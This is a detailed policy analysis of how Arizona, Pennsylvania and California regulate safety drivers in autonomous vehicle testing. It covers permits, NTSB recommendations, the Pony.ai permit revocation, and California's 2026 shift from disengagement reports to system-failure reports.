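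Newer monitoring systems can produce evidence against both the driver and the employer. A driver who ignores five alerts in an hour will find it hard to claim that she did not realise she was distracted. If those alerts also went to a supervisor who did nothing, they are evidence against the employer. So is a driver's report that she feels sleepy, if her manager sends her back out.

### Who carries the liability now

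A developer can bear the financial cost of a death in testing, as Uber did when it settled with Herzberg's family. It can also agree by contract to pay a safety driver's damages and legal fees, but the contract cannot transfer a criminal conviction from the driver to the company.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way an authorised self-driving car drives itself, and makes a company responsible for the car's driving. But to be authorised, a car must be able to drive safely without a human monitoring it. A prototype that depends on a safety driver does not meet that test, so the Act's protection does not cover safety drivers.

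In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. In 2022 prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, a customer rather than a test operator, with vehicular manslaughter. Newsday describes this as probably the first felony case against a motorist using a partly automated system.

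## Permits and what they ask about the safety driver, 2018 to 2026

A state that requires a permit can review a company's arrangements for safety drivers before testing begins and turn the company down if they seem weak. American states have used this power very differently. When Elaine Herzberg died in the Tempe crash, California already required a permit, a training course and a good driving record. Arizona applied only the rules for ordinary traffic to test cars with somebody on board. Pennsylvania, where Uber later resumed testing, wrote its guidance in the summer after the crash.

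### Pennsylvania: from guidance to self-certification

In 2018, Pennsylvania still hoped to pass a law on automated vehicles. Until it did, its transportation department, PennDOT, wanted companies to submit a "notice of testing" (Billington 2018, *PennDOT tightens AV testing oversight requirements*). Along with the notice, companies sent a safety plan or a federal self-assessment, and the names and licence numbers of their safety drivers (Informed Infrastructure, *PennDOT Issues Guidance for Increased Safety Oversight of Highly Automated Vehicles*). They also certified that each driver had passed the company's own training programme, and gave the date. PennDOT strongly recommended, but did not require, clean driving records.

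The guidance was unusual in linking the size of the crew to the car's speed. At 25 mph or above, PennDOT wanted a second person in the car, although a safety driver with additional qualifications could test alone. More protection makes sense at higher speeds because crashes do more harm. But a passenger's warning about a hazard helps most at low speed, so the rule works best if the second person watches the driver.

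Pennsylvania passed Act 130 in November 2022, and it took effect in July 2023. The law authorised vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 to operate with or without a human driver and made PennDOT their sole regulator, according to PennDOT's *Automated Vehicles*. A company now needs a certificate of compliance, which it gets by self-certifying (Walters and Watkins, *PA Governor Signs Autonomous Vehicle Bill*, 2022). The company also approves its own drivers, according to the text in Justia's *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2023).

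PennDOT can deny a company's self-certification form, and it can order the company to stop operating while it reviews the form. The law's section on certificates, *75 Pa. C.S. § 8507*, also requires companies to supply records that PennDOT reasonably needs for enforcement, and the state's transportation secretary can order a company to provide information about a specific safety concern. The Bradford Era's *PennDOT seeks public comment on proposed automated vehicle guidelines* (2024) reported that PennDOT updated its guidelines for vehicles with a driver present in December 2023 and sought comments on proposed new ones in 2024. PennDOT later adopted the new guidelines, which cover driverless operation.

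The law gave Pennsylvania more legal authority over developers than it had in 2018, but the company still makes the initial judgement about its drivers. The duty to supply records could be the most useful part, because PennDOT could use it to ask how often a company's drivers miss staged failures or how often the attention camera records them looking away. The company could answer only if it had kept such figures, which SAE's guideline does not call for.

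### The NTSB's six recommendations

After Tempe, the NTSB wanted every state to require an application and have experts review it. Its own list of results, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, shows two of the six recommendations as closed:

| Addressed to | What the NTSB wanted | Status on the NTSB's list |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Compulsory safety self-assessments (H-19-47) and continuing evaluation of them (H-19-48) | No closure shown |
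| Arizona | An application with a plan for managing risk (H-19-49) and expert review before a permit (H-19-50) | No closure shown |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Inform the states and encourage them to do the same (H-19-51) | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Complete a safety management system (H-19-52) | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The association had the easiest task, which was to tell its members about the crash and encourage them to act. It could not make a state adopt anything. The NTSB closed that recommendation about a year after issuing it, but still notes on its list that many states lack requirements for managing the risks of testing.

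The recommendation to Uber stayed open for more than four years, and another developer has since acquired Uber's unit. The list gives the closing date but not the reason. The NTSB closes recommendations when the recipient has acted or refused to act, or when events have made the request obsolete, so the date does not show whether anyone finished the safety management system.

The four recommendations without a closing date are the ones that would have required a government check before a developer could test on public roads. The NTSB says that no federal requirements for managing safety risk apply to these tests. Self-assessments remain voluntary, NHTSA does not evaluate them, and many contain little meaningful safety or technical information. NHTSA does require developers to report crashes, with or without a safety driver on board, but only after the driver, if there was one, has failed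 to prevent the crash or had no chance to.

The NTSB's two recommendations to Arizona would have dealt most directly with the cause of the Tempe crash, because they called for each application to include a plan for operator inattentiveness. An open recommendation means that the NTSB has not recorded the matter as settled, although the state may have made changes.

Arizona also matters more than most states because so many automated vehicles drive there. It had 435 of the crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021, behind California with 1,352 and ahead of Texas with 237, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. Many of those crashes involved driverless taxis, so the counts indicate where companies operate but don't measure how well safety drivers do their job.

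### What California requires of a safety driver

California has the most detailed rules of the three states. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first regulated testing with a safety driver in 2014 and driverless testing in 2018. It produced the first draft of its latest revision in August 2024 and adopted the revision on 28 April 2026. In June 2026, 36 companies held a permit for drivered testing (road testing with a safety driver on board). Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, of which 4.2 million were driverless, so safety drivers supervised at least 4.8 million.

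The revision changed the definition of a test driver, California's term for a safety driver. The final text, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat whom the company expects to "monitor the driving environment" and supervise both the vehicle and its ADS. The test driver must be able to take physical control at any time and immediately perform the fallback, which means driving the car or bringing it to a safe stop after the ADS fails or leaves the conditions it can handle.

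The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that a driver has to watch what is happening around the vehicle, how its steering and brakes are responding, and how the ADS is reacting to traffic. It makes clear that drivers must not wait for the vehicle to prompt them to intervene.

The accompanying list of duties is looser. It requires the driver to have situational awareness *or* to be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take over. By itself, the list would allow a driver who understood the situation but could not take control in time. The definition rules this out by requiring the ability to take over in every case.

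The definition may matter in court. Lawyers in the Vasquez case argued over whether to compare her with an ordinary motorist or with another person monitoring an automated car. A California prosecutor could now point to a written description of the safety driver's job. The rules also require the safety driver to obey traffic law even while the ADS is driving, unless safety demands otherwise. A police officer who sees a car break a traffic law in automated mode can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

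The firmest requirements concern the driver's driving history. For the three years before the application, a driver must have held a licence, had no more than one violation point and not been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs disqualifies a person for ten years. The company gives the DMV each driver's name and licence number, and the DMV issues each driver a permit.

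Companies must also enrol drivers in the state's Employer Pull Notice Program, through which the DMV tells an employer about new entries on an employee's driving record. A company must immediately remove any driver who no longer qualifies.

Training has to cover the capabilities and limits of the ADS, with behind-the-wheel instruction from an experienced driver, and defensive driving, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The instruction also has to match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system, a requirement close to Koopman and Osyk's point that supervision gets harder as software improves.

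These three items predate the Tempe crash. They appear word for word in the earlier version of the rule in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. California first adopted the rule in 2014 and filed the last amendment to that version on 26 February 2018, three weeks before Herzberg's death. The 2026 text keeps the required course content the same but adds a duty to send the DMV a new course outline within ten business days of a material change.

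California now requires more evidence about remote drivers of test cars than about safety drivers inside them. A remote driver's training must include an assessment of whether that person is ready for the specific tasks assigned, and the company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk of fatigue. The sections on safety drivers contain neither requirement, although a person who sits in a prototype for a whole shift seems at least as likely to tire. The company must certify that its safety drivers are competent and have completed the course, but the rules do not say how it should check.

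The sections on safety drivers do not mention a second crew member or attention cameras. They limit working hours only for people who supervise heavy trucks, who must follow the ordinary limits for truck drivers, usually 11 hours of driving a day. The testing rules set no limit for people who supervise cars, whereas the Assembly's paper says that California's taxi and ride-hailing drivers may not drive more than 12 hours in 24 without a six-hour break.

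### A safety case with little room for the driver

Every company that applies for or renews a drivered testing permit must now submit a description of its safety case, which the DMV can ask outside experts to review. California has adopted much of what the NTSB wanted from Arizona: an application, a structured account of the risks, and people qualified to judge it.

Several of the required topics would have exposed weaknesses at Uber. An applicant must describe its safety management system under the same four headings that the NTSB named in its recommendation to Uber. The applicant must also give examples of safety incidents that the system detected and explain how it dealt with them, which a company that had never looked for incidents would find difficult.

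Another topic is how the ADS fits into the original vehicle. The description may include changes to the car and their effect on its built-in safety features, but these details are optional. A candid applicant in Uber's position would have disclosed that it had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, though the rule would not have required it.

The rules list 14 core topics, four of which apply only to driverless vehicles. None of the other ten is about the safety driver. A careful company would discuss its drivers under operational safety or the safety management system, but another could complete the whole description without saying how often its drivers fail to take over. One of the four driverless topics does mention training for remote staff.

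This omission is awkward because the definition of a safety case calls for an argument that the company's engineering has ensured that the *automated driving system* does not pose an unreasonable risk. That is the right claim for a car that carries passengers by itself, but it is usually false for a prototype at the start of road testing, which is why somebody sits behind the wheel. As Koopman and Osyk argued, the company can reasonably claim instead that the system and the driver together are safe enough.

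Two applicants with equally reliable prototypes could send the DMV the same description of their software, sensors and cybersecurity, even if one applicant's safety drivers missed ten times as many failures as the other's.

The DMV also dropped a proposal that companies send it a modified safety case within ten business days of a material change. Developers had objected that "material" was unclear and that justifying every change would be a burden. The objection was reasonable, since test software changes constantly. But the DMV now receives a new description only with an application or on request, and a drivered permit lasts two years. In that time, a prototype's failures could become rare enough for its drivers to stop expecting them. A requirement to report, for example, a tenfold drop in the failure rate would have been clearer and much less work.

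The applicant describes its evidence but does not submit the evidence itself, which the DMV says can be highly technical and voluminous. Reviewers can ask for more, and outside experts would know what to ask for. How closely the DMV examines safety drivers will therefore depend more on what its reviewers choose to ask for than on the wording of the rules.

### Fifty thousand miles, or half a million

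California now requires companies to go through three phases: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The earlier rules set no minimum distance for any phase. The new minimum is 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

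| | Before driverless testing | Before expanding driverless testing |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicles | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 25,000 more |
| Low-speed vehicles (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 more |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000, of which at least 100,000 in California | 250,000 more, of which at least 50,000 in California |

The right-hand column applies when a company wants to make a change such as adding a new area, road type or vehicle model, or raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. Companies that have already removed safety drivers elsewhere will therefore keep bringing them back for such changes. A company must also keep its drivered permit to hold a driverless one.

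These minimums prevent a company from skipping the supervised phase, but they are weak tests of the vehicle and even weaker tests of the driver. In Phoenix in 2019, Waymo's simulations indicated that its drivers had to prevent or soften a collision about once every 210,000 miles. A company with equally good software would expect very few such events:

light vehicles: 50,000 ÷ 210,000 ≈ 0.24 events

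heavy vehicles: 500,000 ÷ 210,000 ≈ 2.4 events

If these events occur at random, about 79% of light-vehicle programmes and about 9% of heavy-vehicle programmes would complete the first phase without one. The drivers in those programmes would never have had to prevent a crash.

Drivers would have to intervene more often with less mature software, but the light-vehicle minimum of 50,000 miles would still reveal little about how reliably they do so. Suppose a car needs an intervention once every 10,000 miles and its drivers miss one in ten. Over 50,000 miles, they would face about five such events and have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of catching them all, so most companies with this worrying miss rate would finish with a perfect record. Over the 500,000 miles required for trucks, they would face about 50 events, and the chance of a perfect record would be about 0.5%. The truck requirement is therefore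 much more informative, provided that somebody looks for the misses.

Before driverless testing, a company must report its miles, its crashes and hard braking in the previous year, and the system failures that have replaced disengagements in California's reporting. It must also assess its operational data and give the DMV the results. The rules treat all this as evidence about the automated system and do not require the company to separate cases in which the safety driver responded well from cases in which the road was empty.

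The minimums also increase the public's dependence on safety drivers. A truck developer that might have removed its drivers after 200,000 miles must now keep them for at least another 300,000. That is probably safer than running the truck with nobody on board, but it makes the quality of supervision more important, especially in the later miles, when failures are rare.

Up to 400,000 of a truck's first 500,000 miles can come from other states, if conditions there are the same as California's or comparable. The DMV's explanation of "comparable" covers roads, speeds, lanes, weather and signs, but not whether the company used the same crews, shift lengths or attention monitoring in both places. Differences in any of these could affect how many failures the drivers caught.

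Kodiak AI, which develops self-driving trucks, obtained a California permit to test with a safety driver on 13 August 2026, according to The Trucker. California had previously banned automated vehicles as heavy as Kodiak's from its roads, so permits like this one mark the start of automated truck testing in the state. Kodiak's safety drivers must join a drug and alcohol testing programme, which the rules do not require of people who supervise test cars.

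### How Pony.ai lost its permit

The best-known case of a state taking action over safety drivers involves Pony.ai, which tested in California and China. One of its driverless cars crashed in Fremont on 28 October 2021 without hitting another vehicle. On 19 November, the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permit but left in place its permit to test with safety drivers, according to the South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after solo collision*.

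Pony.ai then applied to renew the drivered permit. While reviewing the application, the DMV found "numerous violations" on the driving records of active safety drivers and concluded that the company had failed to monitor those records (UPI, 2022). The DMV revoked the permit on 24 May 2022.

Pony.ai had 41 vehicles and 71 safety drivers on the permit, and it said the DMV's objection concerned three of those drivers, according to Automotive Fleet's *Pony.ai Loses Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles with Driver*. The company also said there had been no reported injuries in 6.8 million test miles since 2017, according to TechNode's *California revokes Pony.ai permit in blow to company's self-driving aspirations* (2022).

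If Pony.ai's count is right, the company lost its entire supervised programme in the state because of about 4% of its drivers. The rule was clear and easy to follow, though the penalty may look harsh, and a company that does not check its drivers' licences may also be neglecting things that are harder to check. Uber's failure to review its cabin video was the same kind of lapse. The penalty also gave every other permit holder a reason to check its own drivers' records.

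The case is less encouraging about the state's ability to detect problems. The DMV keeps driving records itself, so it needed no access to Pony.ai's cars, cameras or logs, yet it found the violations only when the permit came up for renewal. Driving records also measure how people drive, not how well they supervise a car that drives itself. Screening by driving record can pass someone who stops paying attention after three uneventful hours and reject someone with two speeding tickets who might be an excellent monitor. Pony.ai's injury-free miles don't show whether its drivers supervised well either, because the drivers could have missed many failures that happened to hurt nobody.

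According to the Assembly's paper, Pony.ai had a permit again by the end of 2022 and later moved its operations out of California. The paper says that the DMV revoked the company's permit soon after the crash, but press reports from the time describe a suspension at that point and a revocation six months later. The paper counts only two DMV actions against developers since testing began, one against Pony.ai and one against Cruise. The action against Cruise followed a crash with nobody behind the wheel. Neither action was a response to poor supervision by a safety driver.

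The number may be low partly because the DMV's only penalties used to be drastic ones, suspending or revoking a permit. Since April 2026 it has also been able to reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation, or require a safety driver in the car under certain conditions. The DMV can therefore respond to a risky driverless system by requiring a safety driver, without having measured how much protection that driver provides.

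### Who tests the driver

The three states' rules compare as follows:

| | Arizona at the time of the crash | Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance | California's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for drivered tests | No application | Notice of testing | Permit, renewed every two years |
| Training | No special requirement | Company certifies that drivers passed its programme | DMV receives the course outline; company certifies completion |
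| Driving record | No special requirement | Clean record recommended | Limits on points, crashes and drink-driving |
| Second person | No requirement | At 25 mph or above, unless the driver has additional qualifications | No requirement |
| Who judges the driver's performance | The company | The company | The company |

California checks far more than Arizona did and has enforced its requirements. Yet a safety driver can receive a California test permit without showing any official that he or she can catch a prototype's mistakes, although an ordinary learner must drive with an examiner to get a licence. The fees reflect the lack of a driving test. A company pays $3,600 for its first 10 vehicles and 20 drivers, then $50 for each further group of the same size. That $50 comes to at most $2.50 per driver, which is enough to check a record but not to watch anyone drive.

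Britain's BSI specification is a better model for permit paperwork because it calls for evidence that safety drivers are effective. California could require the same evidence by adding one sentence to its list of core topics. The company would still produce the evidence, so the requirement's value would depend on whether reviewers accepted training certificates or insisted on results.

A direct test could be simple. An inspector could visit a company's closed course, pick 30 of its drivers at random, and have each supervise a car that fails once without warning. If all 30 responded in time, the rule of three would put the miss rate at or below about 10% under those conditions. A company would need about 300 trials without a miss to support a claim that its drivers miss only one failure in 100. It could spread those trials over a year of refresher training, with occasional visits from the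 inspector.

Drivers would be unusually alert with an inspector watching, so a bad result would be especially informative. If five of the 30 failed to respond, the DMV would have good reason to doubt the company's drivers on an ordinary night shift, even if their driving records were clean.

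## Disengagement reporting and its removal in California, 2014 to 2026

From 2014, California collected a record of safety drivers' takeovers. Companies with a testing permit had to send the DMV a yearly report on their disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual control. The DMV published the reports, and news sites and campaigners used them to judge the companies. In April 2026 the DMV replaced them with a narrower report on system failures.

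### What the annual reports contained

Each report covered the twelve months to the end of November. According to The Robot Report, each one gave the number of disengagements, their circumstances and locations, and the miles driven in automated mode on public roads. Companies had to file whether they tested with or without a safety driver. When Pegasus Technology Holdings sent no report for 2023, the DMV said it was suspending the company's permit. The State Assembly's count of only two such actions seems to leave this one out.

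According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports excluded private roads, other states, simulation, any system below Level 3, and driving under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service. A company could therefore do most of its testing in Arizona, or call its product driver assistance, and report very little to California.

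According to the California State Assembly paper, the old rules counted a switch to manual control as a disengagement if it followed a detected failure of the technology, or if safe operation required the test driver to switch off the automated mode and "take immediate manual control". Takeovers for other reasons, such as parking for lunch, did not have to be counted.

The first part is fairly clear, because a failure that the system detects usually produces an error message. The second part depends on judgement. If a cyclist wobbles near the car and the safety driver brakes, one company might report the event because its driver thought that safety required braking. Another might replay it in a simulator, find that the car would have slowed by itself, and leave it out. Both readings of the rule are defensible, and The Robot Report notes that each company had to decide for itself what counted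 as a disengagement.

Disengagement rates depend on which takeovers a company counts. In Waymo's Phoenix study, takeovers of any kind were at least a thousand times as common as those that prevented or softened a contact, so counting only the second kind would make the same cars look at least a thousand times better. California's definition fell between these extremes, but it was unclear exactly which takeovers it covered.

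In an earlier rulemaking on driverless testing, the AAA Clubs urged the California DMV to give manufacturers more direction so that their disengagement and crash reports would be more specific and consistent.

### Why miles per disengagement cannot rank companies

People who used the reports usually divided a company's miles by its disengagements. The last reports cover the year to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, gives 3,346,708 miles for Waymo, 1,213,646 for Zoox and 157,561 for Nuro. The sum, 4.7 million, is close to the state's total for supervised testing, so these are presumably miles with a safety driver on board. If so, these three permit holders did nearly all of the state's testing with safety drivers. Tesla reported no test miles for the sixth year running, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), which cites a Reuters investigation.

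Nuro's figures show how people used the ratio:

| Year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog called this a sharp decline and said it was not exactly "a vote of confidence" in a new project involving Uber and Lucid. Chance is an unlikely explanation. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, but it had more than three times as many. The ratio doesn't show the cause. The software may have become worse, or Nuro may have moved it to a different vehicle or onto harder streets. Nuro may also have told its drivers to intervene sooner, which would have made the testing safer.

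Comparing two companies is harder still, because their cars, roads, software and instructions to drivers can all differ at once. The DMV itself said in February 2026 that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Even if everything except the drivers were the same, the ranking could come out backwards. Suppose that two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical software that makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles:

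| | Cautious company | Company that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the drivers catch | 95 | 70 |
| Errors the drivers miss | 5 | 30 |
| Takeovers that proved unnecessary | 405 | 30 |
| Reported disengagements | 500 | 100 |
| Miles per disengagement | 200 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, the company that waits looks five times better, but its drivers miss six times as many dangerous errors. Most of those errors would cause no harm because nobody was in the way, so the DMV would never learn of them.

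The reason is that a disengagement count mixes the machine's performance with the driver's:

reported takeovers per mile = (system failures per mile × share that the driver catches) + unnecessary takeovers per mile

The risk to the public depends on the share of necessary takeovers that the driver misses. The number of reported takeovers falls when the software improves, which lowers the risk, but it also falls when drivers become sleepy or too trusting, which raises the risk. A drop in the count alone therefore does not show whether the risk has fallen or risen.

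In its Tempe report, the NTSB discussed a related warning from Koopman and Osyk about the incentives created by disengagement counts. A developer can lower its count by improving the software, which is slow and expensive, or by making the system slower to give up control or the driver slower to take it. A developer that tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy will look worse than one that tells them to wait.

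Uber and at least one Chinese developer already wanted their safety drivers to hold back from taking control. A public ranking of companies by disengagements gives managers another reason to want drivers to wait.

### What the reports were good for

Despite these faults, the reports were the only regular public record of takeovers that did not end in a crash. The federal reporting order covers only crashes, and Waymo's simulations cover one company in one city. The annual filings recorded takeovers, where they happened, and what the company thought had gone wrong.

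Researchers got useful results from the companies' filings, mostly by avoiding the headline disengagement rate. Dixit and colleagues took takeover times from the early filings, and Chen and Shladover used the reported mileage to calculate crash rates in San Francisco. Reuters also used the mileage, reporting that Tesla had logged zero miles. This was news because, as EVXL recounts, Elon Musk had spent more than a year telling investors that driverless taxis in California were months away.

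The ratio is also more useful for following one company than for comparing several. A threefold rise in Nuro's disengagements would be a serious warning if the company's definition, roads and instructions had stayed the same. The figures gave the DMV a reason to ask Nuro whether these had changed, and how.

Public agencies in San Francisco, where much of the testing takes place, wanted more disengagement data. The city's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), welcomed a draft rule that would have made companies report disengagements monthly instead of yearly. In June 2025, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2025), asked the DMV to set specific performance metrics, including at least the rates of disengagements, collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilised vehicles.

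### How the DMV changed the metric

The California DMV formally proposed its new rules on 25 April 2025, when it still intended to keep disengagement reports, and took written comments until 9 June. In its final explanation of the rules, the DMV describes the industry as "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". Companies argued that drivers often disengage the system for routine or discretionary reasons, particularly in testing with a safety driver, and that other measures are more directly connected to safety.

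The DMV agreed, and its revised text, published on 3 December 2025, replaced disengagements with a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing a destination. According to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), supporters of the change wanted to avoid burdensome "overreporting" of routine events. The public had until 18 December to comment. After another round of changes and comments in January and February, the DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026.

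In its final explanation, the DMV says it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That is a fair description of miles per disengagement as a way to rank companies, but it is too harsh a judgement on the reports as a whole, given what researchers learned from them. It also rests partly on a doubtful account of the old rule. The DMV says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, but the definition quoted by the Assembly covers only detected failures and takeovers that safety required.

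Companies may well have reported more takeovers than they had to, and a count that includes many precautionary takeovers is hard to interpret. But the DMV could have addressed both the industry's complaint and the AAA Clubs' earlier one by asking companies to label each takeover as routine, precautionary or urgent, using the same criteria for each label.

### The new report on system failures

Under the text that the California DMV adopted, a company with a drivered testing permit must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. The report is monthly and falls due on the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month. A company with no failures must say so. For each failure, it gives:

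- the date and time;
- the coordinates, to four decimal places, which locates the event to within about ten metres;
- the cause, chosen from categories such as software, hardware, other road users, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction and loss of communication, with a description in plain language.

The reporting duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which is 26 August 2026 counting from 28 April. The report for September, the first full month, is due on 15 October. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, had asked for public comment on each reporting template, at least six months between the final templates and the start of data collection, and deadlines no earlier than the end of the following month. Legal or political challenges could still change the schedule. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that the California Teamsters have vowed legal action against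 the rules and that some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

The new monthly report is better than the old annual one in several ways. It can reveal a sudden deterioration much sooner. Taking over as a precaution no longer damages the company's record, so drivers have less incentive to wait. Companies must report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they cannot omit one because a simulation predicted no collision. They must also report their automated miles each month, separately for drivered and driverless testing, so anyone with both reports can still calculate a rate.

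Disengagement reports are also a poor record of the safety driver. Companies do not have to report how long the driver took to respond, whether an alert sounded, or how many hours the driver had been working, though some companies' early annual reports did include response times.

Public access is also less certain. The section on system failures does not require the DMV to publish the reports, so outsiders may have to request them. Companies may mark confidential business information, and a redacted version may be subject to disclosure under the state's public records law.

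### A Tempe-like takeover under the new rule

The change of definition matters most for the kind of event that killed Elaine Herzberg. Suppose a test car is travelling at 44 mph with its sensors, computers and brakes all working. The software mistakes a woman pushing a bicycle across the road for a vehicle that will stay in its own lane, so the car does not slow down. The safety driver sees her, brakes hard and stops in time.

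Under the old definition, the company had to report this whether or not anything in the car had broken, because safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control.

Under the new definition, a takeover counts only if it responds to a system failure, which the regulation describes as "a malfunction in an automated driving system and/or other vehicle system". The malfunction must prevent the automated system from reliably performing its part of the driving task "on a sustained basis". Failures include, but are not limited to, situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

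There is a reasonable argument that the company must report the takeover. The regulation's definition of the driving task includes recognising and classifying objects and preparing a response, and the software misclassified an object. The list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV intended to cover more than hardware failures. A system that regularly misjudges people who cross between junctions arguably cannot perform the driving task reliably on a sustained basis, even if it handles everything else well.

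The argument against reporting is stronger because it starts from the central word in the definition, "malfunction", which normally means that something has stopped working as intended. In this example the software did what its designers had written, but their design was inadequate. Its performance also wasn't "degraded" in the ordinary sense of being worse than usual, because it would have made the same mistake on any other day.

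The regulation draws this distinction elsewhere. A company's description of its safety case must cover both "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function". Engineers use the first term for hazards that arise when a component or program fails, and the second for hazards when everything works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. The mispredicted pedestrian is the second kind. The DMV evidently knew the difference, yet it defined a reportable failure in the language of functional safety.

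The April 2025 proposal put the definition in the rules for deployed vehicles, and the DMV later copied it into the rules for testing. The final deployment rules apply this kind of report to Level 3 cars, in which a person must be ready to take over. Counting malfunctions makes sense for a finished product, because the developer has supposedly already shown that the design is safe. But a prototype is on the road because nobody has shown that yet, and its worst errors may occur while every part is working.

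Under the rule's text, the company probably does not have to report the takeover. A cautious company might report it anyway, and the DMV could still issue guidance that adopts the broader reading. Until it does, two companies can experience the same kind of event and file different reports, the inconsistency the AAA Clubs complained of under the old system. The new rule also gives companies a reason to prefer the narrow reading, since they can keep a takeover out of the count by calling it "precautionary." The disengagement rates SFCTA requested would have included this event, but a rate calculated from the new reports may leave it out.

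The hard-braking report would not cover the driver's braking in the example, however hard she pressed the pedal, because it applies only when the *automated system* brakes. Companies must report such braking when it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

The braking report may create a new version of the old incentive. A developer in California that delayed emergency braking, as Uber did, could report fewer braking events but would then depend more on its safety drivers. The DMV also asks what object caused the system to brake and accepts "no recognized object" as an answer, so the reports should at least show false alarms at companies that let their cars brake.

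The DMV can ask for more detail about a reported failure, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data and video showing what the software was tracking. These records would reveal a misclassified pedestrian within minutes. However, this power applies to system failures, so whether the DMV knows to ask depends largely on how the company classifies the event. The DMV also has a broader power to request information about safety incidents, but it must first hear of the incident.

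### Failures that the driver missed

Neither the old reports nor the new ones cover a dangerous error that the safety driver fails to notice and that happens to hurt nobody, because both depend on a takeover. Suppose the pedestrian in the example sees the car coming and steps back while the driver is looking at the tablet. The software never reacts, and the car drives on.

| Event in a drivered test | Old disengagement report | New system-failure report | Another 2026 report |
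|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the driver takes over | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working software mispredicts a pedestrian; the driver brakes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Same error; the driver misses it and the pedestrian steps back | No | No | No |
| Same error; the driver misses it and the system brakes hard at the last moment | No | No | Braking event, if the limit is 35 mph or more |
| Same error; the driver misses it and the car hits the pedestrian | No | No | Crash |

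The new rule does not appear to cover missed failures. One sentence requires companies to report "all" system failures, regardless of what a simulation predicts, but the sentence before it refers to instances in which a test driver took over, and the DMV has explained that the duty applies "only" to those. Even on a broader reading, a company could report only the failures it had found, and the section does not require it to look for others.

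Under the old system, missed failures improved a company's score, measured in miles per disengagement. The car in the example added another mile to the total but no disengagement. Dividing miles by reported failures under the new system would have the same flaw.

A company could find many of these events in its own logs. Engineers can compare the recorded path of each pedestrian and vehicle with the path the software predicted a few seconds earlier. They can then pick out the moments when the car came close to hitting someone and neither the system nor the driver reacted in time. If a company found 10 such moments in a year, and 90 similar ones in which the driver had taken over, its drivers would have missed about one in ten.

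The DMV could ask for those two numbers in the same monthly file. Companies would need a common definition of a close call, such as passing within a set time of a collision, or they would again count different things. Both numbers would also be too low, because a log contains only what the sensors detected, so neither would include a pedestrian whom both the car and the driver failed to see.

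## Safety monitors in other seats and the step to driverless testing, 2025 to 2026

California's reports on takeovers and system failures are based on the assumption that someone on board can drive the car, and the state defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Each car instead carried a safety operator in the front passenger seat to intervene when needed, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. Most of the early riders were influencers or selected customers.

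### Tesla's monitors in Austin

A monitor in the passenger seat sees the road almost as well as a driver does and can reach the steering wheel, but not the pedals. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes the Austin cars as Model Ys with the usual physical controls, and says the software reportedly ignores a passenger who tugs on the wheel. If the software also did this while monitors were on board, a monitor would have needed some other control, such as a stop button, to prevent a crash.

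Motional, another robotaxi developer, says it used a similar arrangement, with a "safety steward" in the passenger seat who monitored the route and could stop the vehicle. It says no steward ever had to. This could mean that the software was very good or that the stewards overlooked its mistakes, and distinguishing between the two would require the mileage and a search of the logs for missed errors. Motional called the tests driverless because nobody sat in the driver's seat, but the steward was still supervising the car.

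In December 2025 Tesla began testing in Austin with the front passenger seat empty, and in January 2026 it offered rides that way. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced drives with "no safety monitor in the car". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said a small number of these cars would run alongside a larger fleet that still had monitors.

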